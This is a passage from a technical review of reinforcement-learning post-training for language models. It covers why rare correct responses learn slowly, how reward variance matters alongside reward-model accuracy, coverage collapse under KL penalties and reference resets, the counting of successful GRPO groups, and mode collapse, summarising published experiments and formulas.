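A response's advantage, r(i) − J, is how much better its reward is than the policy's average. Each response's parameter moves by its probability times its advantage, multiplied by the learning rate. In the three-response example, C has the highest reward and an advantage of 1.68, but its probability is only 0.02, so its parameter moves by 0.034 times the learning rate. B has an advantage of only 0.68, but its probability is 0.28, so its parameter moves by 0.19 times the learning rate, almost six times as far.

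Suppose one response is correct and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. If the correct response has probability p, the average reward is also p, and the correct response's parameter moves by p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.000999 at p = 0.001, which is about 250 times smaller.

Progress slows by even more than that, because a small change in the parameter of a rare response also has little effect on its probability. With very small steps, p grows at the rate

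dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²,

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Starting from p = 0.001, the policy needs 506 units of t to reach one half. It spends 251 of them getting from 0.001 to 0.002, and fewer than 7 getting from 0.1 to 0.5. Someone watching the reward would see a long flat line followed by a sudden rise, even though the same rule governs every step. Starting from p = 0.01 would take only 54 units.

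The Gibbs formula doesn't show this delay. At β = 0.145, the optimal policy for this problem is right half of the time, however long training takes to reach it.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In a large group, this changes the signal from p(1 − p) to its square root, so the signal at p = 0.001 is about 16 times weaker than at p = 0.5, instead of about 250 times weaker. The division has no effect on a group in which every response fails.

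### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For any reward, the variance under the policy is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses. This variance is low when the policy's usual responses all get similar scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that low reward variance slows training. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

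This theorem covers any network that produces tokens through a softmax, not just tabular policies, although the constant depends on response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. It gives only a minimum time. Cutting the variance V by a factor of 1,000 raises that minimum by a factor of 10, but the actual time in the two-response example grows roughly in proportion to 1/V, so it rises by a factor of about 1,000.

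Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce very low reward variance. Suppose it gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and gives −1 to the worse response D, which the policy almost never produces. The ranking is perfect, but the differences among A, B and C are 100 times smaller than in the true reward. The reward variance is therefore 10,000 times lower, and the parameters of those responses move 100 times more slowly.

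For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can do it quickly. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

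They tested the prediction with learned rewards. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, in place of human judgement to label pairs of responses, then trained five reward models on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while preserving the ranking. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against each one with RLOO.

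| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
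| ArmoRM with shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the seven rewards ranked in the same order by variance as by increase in training reward. The correlation between variance and the increase in gold reward, as measured by ArmoRM, was 0.83, and it was 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The reward with shrunken differences raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes, training on some learned rewards raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

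High variance helped only early in training, while accuracy affected how much a run could eventually raise the gold reward. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell, as in the overoptimisation experiments described earlier. Runs with accurate rewards also tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence.

In this experiment, accuracy on UltraFeedback responses correlated negatively with improvement. That result depends on which rewards were compared, because the two perfectly accurate ones also had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship.

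A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed from policy to policy. The theory predicts this, because the same scores can separate one policy's usual responses but not another's. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise as much. The trained policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and the largest reward model had 8 billion. Although the labels came from a model rather than people, the experiment directly tested preference-trained rewards, and the ranking of methods predicted by the bandit theory was mostly correct.

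*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the theorem into a training method. For each group of responses, the method replaces the rewards with new ones that keep the same average and order but have the greatest possible variance. This pushes the higher rewards up to the maximum and the lower ones down to the minimum, with at most one value in between. The paper reports more efficient training than with ordinary GRPO, but it isn't clear that the variance theorem explains this. The version of GRPO it starts from divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages in each group have the same spread before and after the adjustment. Only the shape of the rewards changes, becoming closer to simple passes and fails.

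*MMR1* (2025) uses reward variance to choose training prompts for a model that reasons about images and text. It complements the theorem on minimum training time by proving that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update is at least the prompt's reward variance times a positive constant that depends on the model.

### When reward rises and the best response disappears

Under the gradient formula, a response's parameter can rise while its probability falls, because another response's parameter is rising faster and the probabilities must sum to one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can drive the best response's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps improving. They call this coverage collapse.

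The simulated example has one prompt and 102 responses. Response 1 is the best, with a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. Response 2 has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. The other 100 responses each have a reward of 0 and share the remaining probability equally. This is a good base model by the usual standard, since it writes the best response once in every 16 attempts on average.

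| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Each useless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability at the start | 0.0625 | 0.333 | 0.0060 |
| Advantage | 0.67 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Movement of the parameter | 0.042 | 0.157 | −0.002 |
| Probability partway through | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.0006 |
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Movement of the parameter | 0.002 | 0.043 | −0.0005 |

At the start, response 2's parameter rises almost four times as fast as response 1's because response 2 is over five times as likely. Response 2 soon gains most of the probability, mainly from the useless responses, which raises the average reward from 0.33 to about 0.75. Response 1 also loses probability to response 2. Partway through, response 1's probability falls by about 4 per cent per step at a learning rate of 1, even though it still has the largest advantage and its parameter is still rising.

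Once the useless responses are nearly gone, the average reward levels off near 0.8. The policy can then improve only by shifting probability from response 2 to response 1, but the signal for that shift is proportional to response 1's probability, which is now tiny. This run started with p above 0.06 but has reached the same kind of plateau as a run that starts with p = 0.001.

The calculation uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses is the cause. When the leading responses are equally good, the same tendency of likely responses to pull ahead affects which of them survive. The next section discusses this effect on diversity.

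### Why a fixed penalty doesn't prevent the collapse

A KL penalty may not solve the problem, even when the objective has the right optimum. In the simulation, β was 0.042, which is about as large as it can be while the optimal policy still earns at least 0.99. The optimum at this β is the Gibbs policy, which gives response 1 a probability of 95 per cent.

The penalty acts like a bonus of β log(π₀/π) for a response that has become rarer than in the base model. If response 1 falls from 1/16 to one in 10,000, its bonus is only 0.27. The gradient multiplies that bonus by the response's probability, as it does the reward, so the pull back towards the base model is weakest when a response has nearly disappeared. A much stronger penalty would preserve response 1 but also keep the policy near the base model. At β = 1.28, the optimal policy's reward is only 0.47.

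Huang and colleagues prove a general version in which the best response starts with probability 1/6, the second-best starts with probability 1/3, and their rewards differ by 3ε. To get within ε of the best reward and stay there, training must pass through a policy that gives the best response a probability of order exp(−1/(4√ε)). The number of training steps required is also exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a KL penalty.

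The exponential result applies to the last small gain in reward. With ε = 0.01 and the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the explicit lower bound on training time is only about one step. With ε = 0.0001, it is more than 50 billion steps, but the second-best response is then only 0.0003 worse than the best, so a stalled run loses almost no reward. The simulation is more relevant to practice because the gap between the two responses is 0.2. Training with the fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99.

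### What resetting the reference does

The proposed remedy is to use a strong penalty and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If training solved each round exactly, a round would multiply every probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. After k rounds, the policy would be

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k·r(y)/β),

which is the Gibbs policy for the original reference with β divided by k. The final policy is the same as under a weak fixed penalty, but the route is different. Each exact round makes the best response more likely or leaves its probability unchanged, so coverage never gets worse.

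In the simulation, Huang and colleagues set β to 1.28 and reset the reference every 100 steps. About 30 exact rounds would reach a reward of 0.99, and the run reached it after 2,911 steps. Resetting every 10 steps cut the number of steps to 520. They also prove that approximate versions work if each round gets close enough to its target. For policies that adjust weights on fixed features, with rewards linear in those features, the number of steps then grows polynomially in 1/ε and the base model's coverage.

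Their paper contains no experiments on language models, but they point out that the recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reset the reference periodically, and that the training objective for the Kimi models has a similar effect. The ProRL researchers introduced resets because the KL penalty had begun to dominate the loss and slow updates, which fits the argument that a fixed reference holds training back. But these recipes differ from others in many ways, so their success doesn't show that resets prevented a collapse. Other successful reasoning recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty. The theory implies that coverage can collapse under these recipes, but not that it will on every problem.

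The theory also assumes that the training reward is the right one. Each reset lets the policy move further from the base model, which is useful when a program checks the answers. But when a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, each reset removes some of the protection against overoptimisation.

### Counting successful groups

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which adds another way to stall. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. A policy that succeeds with probability p produces at least one success in a group of g responses with probability

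1 − (1 − p)^g.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found that summing this probability over all the groups in a run predicts whether the run will learn a rare behaviour. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a different tool works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the training puzzles showed a timely switch, so they could set how rare the right action was and calculate its chance of success before reinforcement learning began.

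They then trained the models with GRPO on a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise, which makes this a study of RLVR. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and the other 19 learned it for some. A successful run could learn to switch for a rule without ever having tried switching for that rule, which a tabular policy can't do.

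Across 400 runs, the chance of taking off was one in ten when the expected number of successful groups was about 10, one in two at about 35, and nine in ten at about 80. If a single success were enough, the chance would reach one in two at an expected count of only 0.7. The runs needed far more than one success, presumably because other updates kept strengthening the usual action.

For example, if p = 0.001 and training uses groups of 16 responses, each group has a 1.59 per cent chance of containing at least one success. An expected total of 35 successful groups therefore requires 35/0.0159, or about 2,200 groups, which is roughly 35,000 responses. The table gives the number of responses for other cases with the same threshold of 35.

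| Chance of success | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 410 | 690 | 9,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,600 | 3,800 | 9,700 |
| 0.001 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |

Large groups waste responses when success is fairly common, because a second success in a group adds nothing to the count. When success is very rare, group size hardly matters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that with 102,400 attempts at one of the more common switches, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. When they showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs with groups of 256 took off.

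The count also gave an accurate prediction for a switch that no run had learned on the original budget. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the predicted 15.1. Restarting from the base model made success less likely, because each restart discarded the gradual progress made so far. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 seeds took off in one continuous run, but only 3 of 10 did when the budget was split into eight attempts.

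When the switch was too rare for any run to take off, training reduced its initial probability by a quarter to a half. Training kept strengthening the competing action, the key, because it worked in most puzzles. This resembles coverage collapse and happened in actual transformers, though here the updates came from samples and the competing action usually worked.

Twelve changes to the training recipe moved the threshold but did not change what predicted take-off. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups to take off. A strong KL penalty, or dividing advantages by the standard deviation, raised the number needed by about half. Varying model size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference.

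The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe, so the table above illustrates the pattern but doesn't predict results for large models. The researchers tried to extend the study to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, but it made too many invalid moves for them to run the reinforcement learning. The count also doesn't carry over directly to training on human preferences, because a learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so nearly every group produces some update. The difficulty there is that the score differences may not reflect quality, and reward variance and accuracy are better guides to this than the count.

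### Can a developer predict the outcome beforehand?

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before starting RLVR, and choose the checkpoint with the best pass@1, which is the chance that a single attempt is correct. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that this checkpoint can be the worst starting point. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the same data, then trained every checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of 8 and no KL penalty. They repeated this with three random seeds.

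They also measured each checkpoint's entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Their final measure was the highest pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct) reached during GRPO.

| Passes over the data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
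| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Longer fine-tuning raised pass@1 but worsened the results of the training that followed. Those results had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with pass@1. Pass@64 was between 90 and 93 per cent for every checkpoint, so it was little help in choosing between them.

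Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy predicts the outcome better than pass@k. In their data, higher entropy went with better results, as expected. Higher pass@1 unexpectedly went with worse results, and that correlation was slightly stronger. With only 15 runs, and with entropy and pass@1 both changing as fine-tuning continued, we can't conclude from the experiment that low entropy caused the poor results. The entropy measure is also narrow, because it covers only the first token after the prompt.

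The explanation uses the same variance as before. In a group of g responses, the expected variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. With groups of 8, most groups contain no success, and so give no signal, once p falls below 8.3 per cent. In one seed, the checkpoint with the longest fine-tuning dropped to a pass@1 of 2 per cent by step 200, where about 85 per cent of groups would give no signal. This explains why the run then struggled to recover, but not why it fell initially, since all the checkpoints started well above the threshold and a missing signal can't by itself make a policy worse.

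Whether training takes off may depend partly on how success is spread across problems. Suppose the average pass@1 is 15 per cent. If every problem has a 15 per cent success rate, 73 per cent of groups of 8 contain a success. If the model always solves 15 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, all the answers in each group get the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. If p is the success rate on a problem and m is the average pass@1, the average of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p across problems. Fine-tuning that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise its score while reducing what GRPO can learn from. The high pass@64 of the Qwen checkpoints rules out the extreme case for them, but not a milder version.

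The entropy check worked less well elsewhere. On a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 as fine-tuning continued, but the best pass@10 stayed between 86 and 89 per cent. The checkpoint with the highest entropy did slightly worse than the others. Pass@1 was at least 35 per cent throughout, so the model had plenty of successes to learn from. The proposed cutoff of 0.18 nats was also wrong for some Qwen checkpoints. In one seed, it would accept a checkpoint that went on to reach 58.5 per cent and reject one that reached 76.5 per cent.

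*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that two other measures, pass@64 and generalisation loss (how well a fine-tuned model predicts held-out examples), forecast the results of reinforcement learning clearly better than pass@1. This is compatible with Aphale and Liu's finding, because they compared checkpoints that barely differed in pass@64, while *Quagmires* covered a wider variety of fine-tuned models. Pass@64 can show that a model lacks the successes it needs, and entropy may help when several models have similar pass@64. Neither accounts for the training budget or group size. The count of successful groups does, but nobody has yet tested it on a large pretrained model.

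## Why does training narrow the range of responses?

Experiments show that reinforcement learning often reduces the variety of a language model's responses. Bandit theory makes two predictions about this that seem to conflict. Without a KL penalty, one of several equally good responses should gradually displace the others. With a penalty, the optimal policy keeps equally good responses in their original proportions but turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Some trained models end up less varied than this optimal policy. Neither prediction distinguishes variety in wording from variety in meaning.

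### How equally good responses drift apart

In a tabular softmax policy, each response's parameter moves by its probability times its advantage. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their parameters, so for responses 1 and 2

d/dt log(π(1)/π(2)) = π(1)·A(1) − π(2)·A(2),

where A is the advantage. If both responses earn the same reward, they have the same advantage and the right-hand side becomes (π(1) − π(2))·A. As long as A is positive, whichever response started ahead pulls further ahead.

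Suppose responses 1 and 2 each earn a reward of 1 and a third response earns 0. With exact gradients, the probabilities change as follows, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, as in the previous section.

| Time | 0 | 6 | 14 | 62 | 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Response 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Useless response | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
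| Ratio of 1 to 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 14 | 51 |

Response 2 gains probability at first, because both good responses take it from the useless one. It then loses probability to response 1, even though the two are equally good. The advantage of the good responses equals the useless response's probability, so this shift slows as the useless response disappears. Late in training, the ratio of response 1's probability to response 2's grows only about as fast as the square root of training time.

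*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses the same equation to argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable and exponentially fast, whatever the penalty. This goes too far, because when rewards are equal, the advantage shrinks too quickly for exponential growth. Every split between responses 1 and 2 earns the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't favour either. The drift comes from the gradient step, which multiplies each advantage by the response's probability. The exact rounds in the previous section, which multiply each probability by exp(r/β), would leave the ratio at 2.

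### How sampling noise breaks a tie

Real training estimates gradients from samples, which can break a tie that exact gradients would preserve. Suppose only two responses exist, both earn a reward of 1, and each has a probability of one half. A single update of REINFORCE without a baseline breaks this tie. If it samples response 1, the log ratio of response 1's probability to response 2's rises by the learning rate. If it samples response 2, the log ratio falls by the same amount.

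Once response 1 has a probability of 0.9, drawing it raises the log ratio by 0.2 times the learning rate, while drawing response 2 lowers it by 1.8 times the learning rate. The expected change is zero, but most updates are now small, so the policy tends to stay lopsided for a long time.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state a general collapse theorem for a tabular policy with any number of good responses, which earn a reward of 1, and one bad response, which earns 0. If the learning rate is small enough and there is no KL penalty, training with REINFORCE or GRPO drives the probability of just one of the good responses toward 1 with certainty.

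The proof has a gap that matters for REINFORCE. It requires the other responses' odds against the leader to shrink on average, but it shows only that the leader's odds against them grow on average, which doesn't imply the first. In the two-response case, the log ratio has no average drift, so a run that has settled on one response can eventually switch to the other. The run still spends a growing share of its time close to a single response, so the theorem's practical conclusion still holds.

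GRPO makes no update when every response in a group gets the same reward. Once the bad response is rare, this is true of nearly every group, and the probabilities of the good responses drift apart only when a group includes the bad one. GRPO therefore preserves whatever variety is left on a problem that the model always solves.

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, alignment researchers TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had already suspected that the update rule contributes to this narrowing. They proposed a different advantage formula that limits the total reinforcement each action can receive. They described their results beyond the tabular case as mixed, because the policy did not collapse but it was unclear what it would converge to. A later section covers whether motives could become locked in as responses do.

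### What the KL penalty preserves and what it magnifies

With a KL penalty, the optimum is the Gibbs policy G, and the ratio between two responses has a simple form:

log(G(1)/G(2)) = log(π₀(1)/π₀(2)) + (r(1) − r(2))/β.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the optimal policy keeps the reference ratio for every β. In the example above, it keeps responses 1 and 2 at two to one however weak the penalty is. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, it converges to these proportions, so it can't make the good responses more evenly balanced than they were at the start.

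Without a KL penalty, every split of probability between equally good responses is optimal, so the gradient steps and sampling noise determine which one becomes more likely. Even a weak penalty makes the reference model's ratio the only optimal one. But a weak penalty pulls only weakly towards that ratio, so a run may drift far from it before training ends.

When two responses have different rewards, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. A reward gap of 0.05 at β = 0.01 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(5), or about 148. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 multiplies it by more than 10⁴³. Magnification probably matters more than drift in preference training, because a learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. Magnification can also erase minority preferences, as a later section explains. In RLVR, however, exact ties are common because every correct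 answer usually earns 1.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this formula that training can lose variety because it optimises its objective correctly. They also used the formula to predict when a policy should switch between two good responses, and tested the prediction in a small simulation without a language model. The rewards were 0.75 and 1, and the first response was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely when β is 0.25/log(6.7), or about 0.13. The trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

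*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response with a positive probability under the reference model keeps one after training. The probabilities do stay positive, but a response 10⁴³ times less likely than another will never appear in practice.

### Is the direction of the penalty to blame?

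KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual "reverse" KL averages log(π/π₀) over the trained policy's responses, while "forward" KL averages log(π₀/π) over the reference policy's responses. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) both attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, which is often said to favor one cluster of good responses and ignore the others.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reputation is misleading for a flexible policy. Under a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

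π(y) = β·π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally good responses again keep their reference ratio, so switching to forward KL can't rescue a good response that was rare to begin with.

The direction of the penalty matters when rewards differ. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0.95 and β = 0.01. The best policy under a forward penalty makes the first response about 10 times as likely as the second, compared with 148 times under a reverse penalty. A forward penalty can therefore preserve more variety among responses with nearly equal rewards, but not among those with exactly equal rewards.

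### Do trained policies keep the predicted proportions?

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They ran this with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one run with the standard penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred.

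This is more collapse than the Gibbs formula predicts, since the optimal policy would still sometimes answer 2. If some runs also settled on 2, as the word "most" implies, the formula can't explain that either, because it predicts the same preference in every run. Drift and sampling noise can explain both results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the training process causes the collapse than that the objective does.

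Changing the objective still helped. MARA, the researchers' remedy, raises the reward of rarer good responses just enough to cancel their lower probability under the reference model. This turns the KL penalty into a bonus for spreading probability evenly over the good responses. Many runs with MARA gave 1 and 2 almost equally often while still learning the format.

Sinha and colleagues proposed dividing each response's reward by how often its answer appears in the group. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that each trained model produced:

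| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with rewards divided by frequency | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

Both methods used a KL penalty, so the large difference between them shows that the training signal strongly influences variety. But the comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. These experiments and the 1-or-2 test used automatically checked answers. The same drift could occur under a learned reward, but small differences in score would also affect training.

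### When the penalty in the code differs from the penalty in the theory

The Gibbs formula applies only if training follows the gradient of the penalised objective, and many implementations don't. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens:

K1 = log(π/π₀)

K3 = π₀/π − 1 + log(π/π₀)

Both estimates have the right average, because the average of π₀/π over the policy's own samples is 1. K3 is popular because it is less noisy. But changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples, so an estimate with the right average can still have a gradient with the wrong average.

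Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues tried all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used math problems with checked answers and updated each policy only on its own fresh samples.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
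| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Incorrect | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Incorrect | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't hold the policy near the reference, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Putting K1 in the reward is correct, and it also gave better results than the other combinations on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

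InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the Gibbs formula describes its goal reasonably well. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. In a one-step bandit problem, the gradient of K3 in the loss is exactly that of the forward KL divergence, so the optimum is the forward-KL policy above. This algebra also applies to learned rewards. When the samples come from an older policy, none of the four combinations has the correct gradient.

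Other runs have no penalty, so only the analysis of training dynamics applies to them. Much of the evidence on entropy comes from these runs.

### Does a model trade variety for reward?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy, averaged over tokens, fell steeply in every case. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, it had fallen by 73 per cent, and the models had achieved 76 per cent of their eventual improvement. Cui and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

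R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is benchmark performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each case. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no higher than b − a. They interpret this as a trade in which the model spends entropy to gain performance until it has none left.

Their explanation is that entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. In the earlier three-response example, the most common response is the worst, so training should increase entropy at first. Entropy is 0.68 nats in the reference policy. It rises to 0.94 in the Gibbs policy at β = 1, as probability moves towards B and C, then drops to 0.55 at β = 0.25, when C dominates. In language models, entropy falls almost from the start because likely tokens are usually good already.

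*No Free Lunch* (2025) also reports that performance rises as entropy falls during RLVR. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that performance does not always rise when entropy falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip and no KL penalty. With clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved. On a harder set of problems, a policy could also become very concentrated without becoming more accurate.

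Coin-flip rewards are unusual, so these runs don't refute the fitted curve for ordinary training. But they do show that low entropy doesn't make a model accurate.

The curve also depends on the training recipe, so b − a is a forecast for one recipe rather than a limit on what a model can learn. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that restrict how much training updates the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for their code, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Sampling temperature also matters, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) cites a theorem that REINFORCE tends to raise entropy when it samples at a high temperature and to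 lower it at a low temperature.

### Fewer solved problems over many attempts

Loss of variety can also lower pass@k. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt has a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent, but one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 50 per cent.

Dang and colleagues used PPO to further train several fine-tuned checkpoints of Qwen-2.5-0.5B on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k sometimes fell for larger k. *The Choice of Divergence* describes this pattern as frequent in RLVR.

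Drift between equally good responses can't cause such a fall in pass@k, because a model that settles on one correct solution to a problem is no less likely to solve that problem. With exact gradients, a tabular policy and small steps, the success rate on each training problem can only rise, and pass@k rises with it for every k. A fall must therefore come from something this idealized setting leaves out, such as sampling noise that leads the model to settle on a wrong answer, or updates on one problem that change the answers to another.

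A remedy found by Dang and colleagues suggests that the network's shared parameters contribute to the narrowing. They averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k. It was also a better starting point for GRPO than either checkpoint. Raising the sampling temperature also increased variety, but it lowered pass@1.

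### Variety in wording and variety in meaning

A bandit model counts every distinct string as a separate arm, so two paraphrases of one argument are as different as two opposing arguments. Entropy has the same limitation. The entropy of a model's responses is the sum of two parts:

H(response) = H(meaning) + H(wording given meaning).

A model's responses can have high entropy even when they all make the same argument. A model that makes one argument in 100 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 4.6 nats, while one that makes four different arguments equally often, each in one fixed wording, has an entropy of only 1.4 nats. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes semantic entropy from token entropy, using the first to order the training questions and the second to decide where to restrict updates.

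GX-Chen and colleagues found that the two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then measured the variety of its answers to open-ended questions:

| Model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
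| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training increased variety in wording but reduced variety in meaning, as measured by text embeddings. The changes in the last column for GRPO and RLOO are well within the margin of error. MARA did not restore variety of meaning on the embedding measure, although its forward version produced more distinct kinds of answer. This result is the most relevant one here to human preferences because the reward came from a learned model rather than an answer checker.

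The wording of these models became more varied, so the prediction that one response crowds out the rest is wrong if each string is an arm. The prediction fits them better if each meaning is an arm. The Gibbs formula still holds as long as the reward depends only on meaning. A meaning's reference probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so a view that the base model can express in many ways starts with an advantage.

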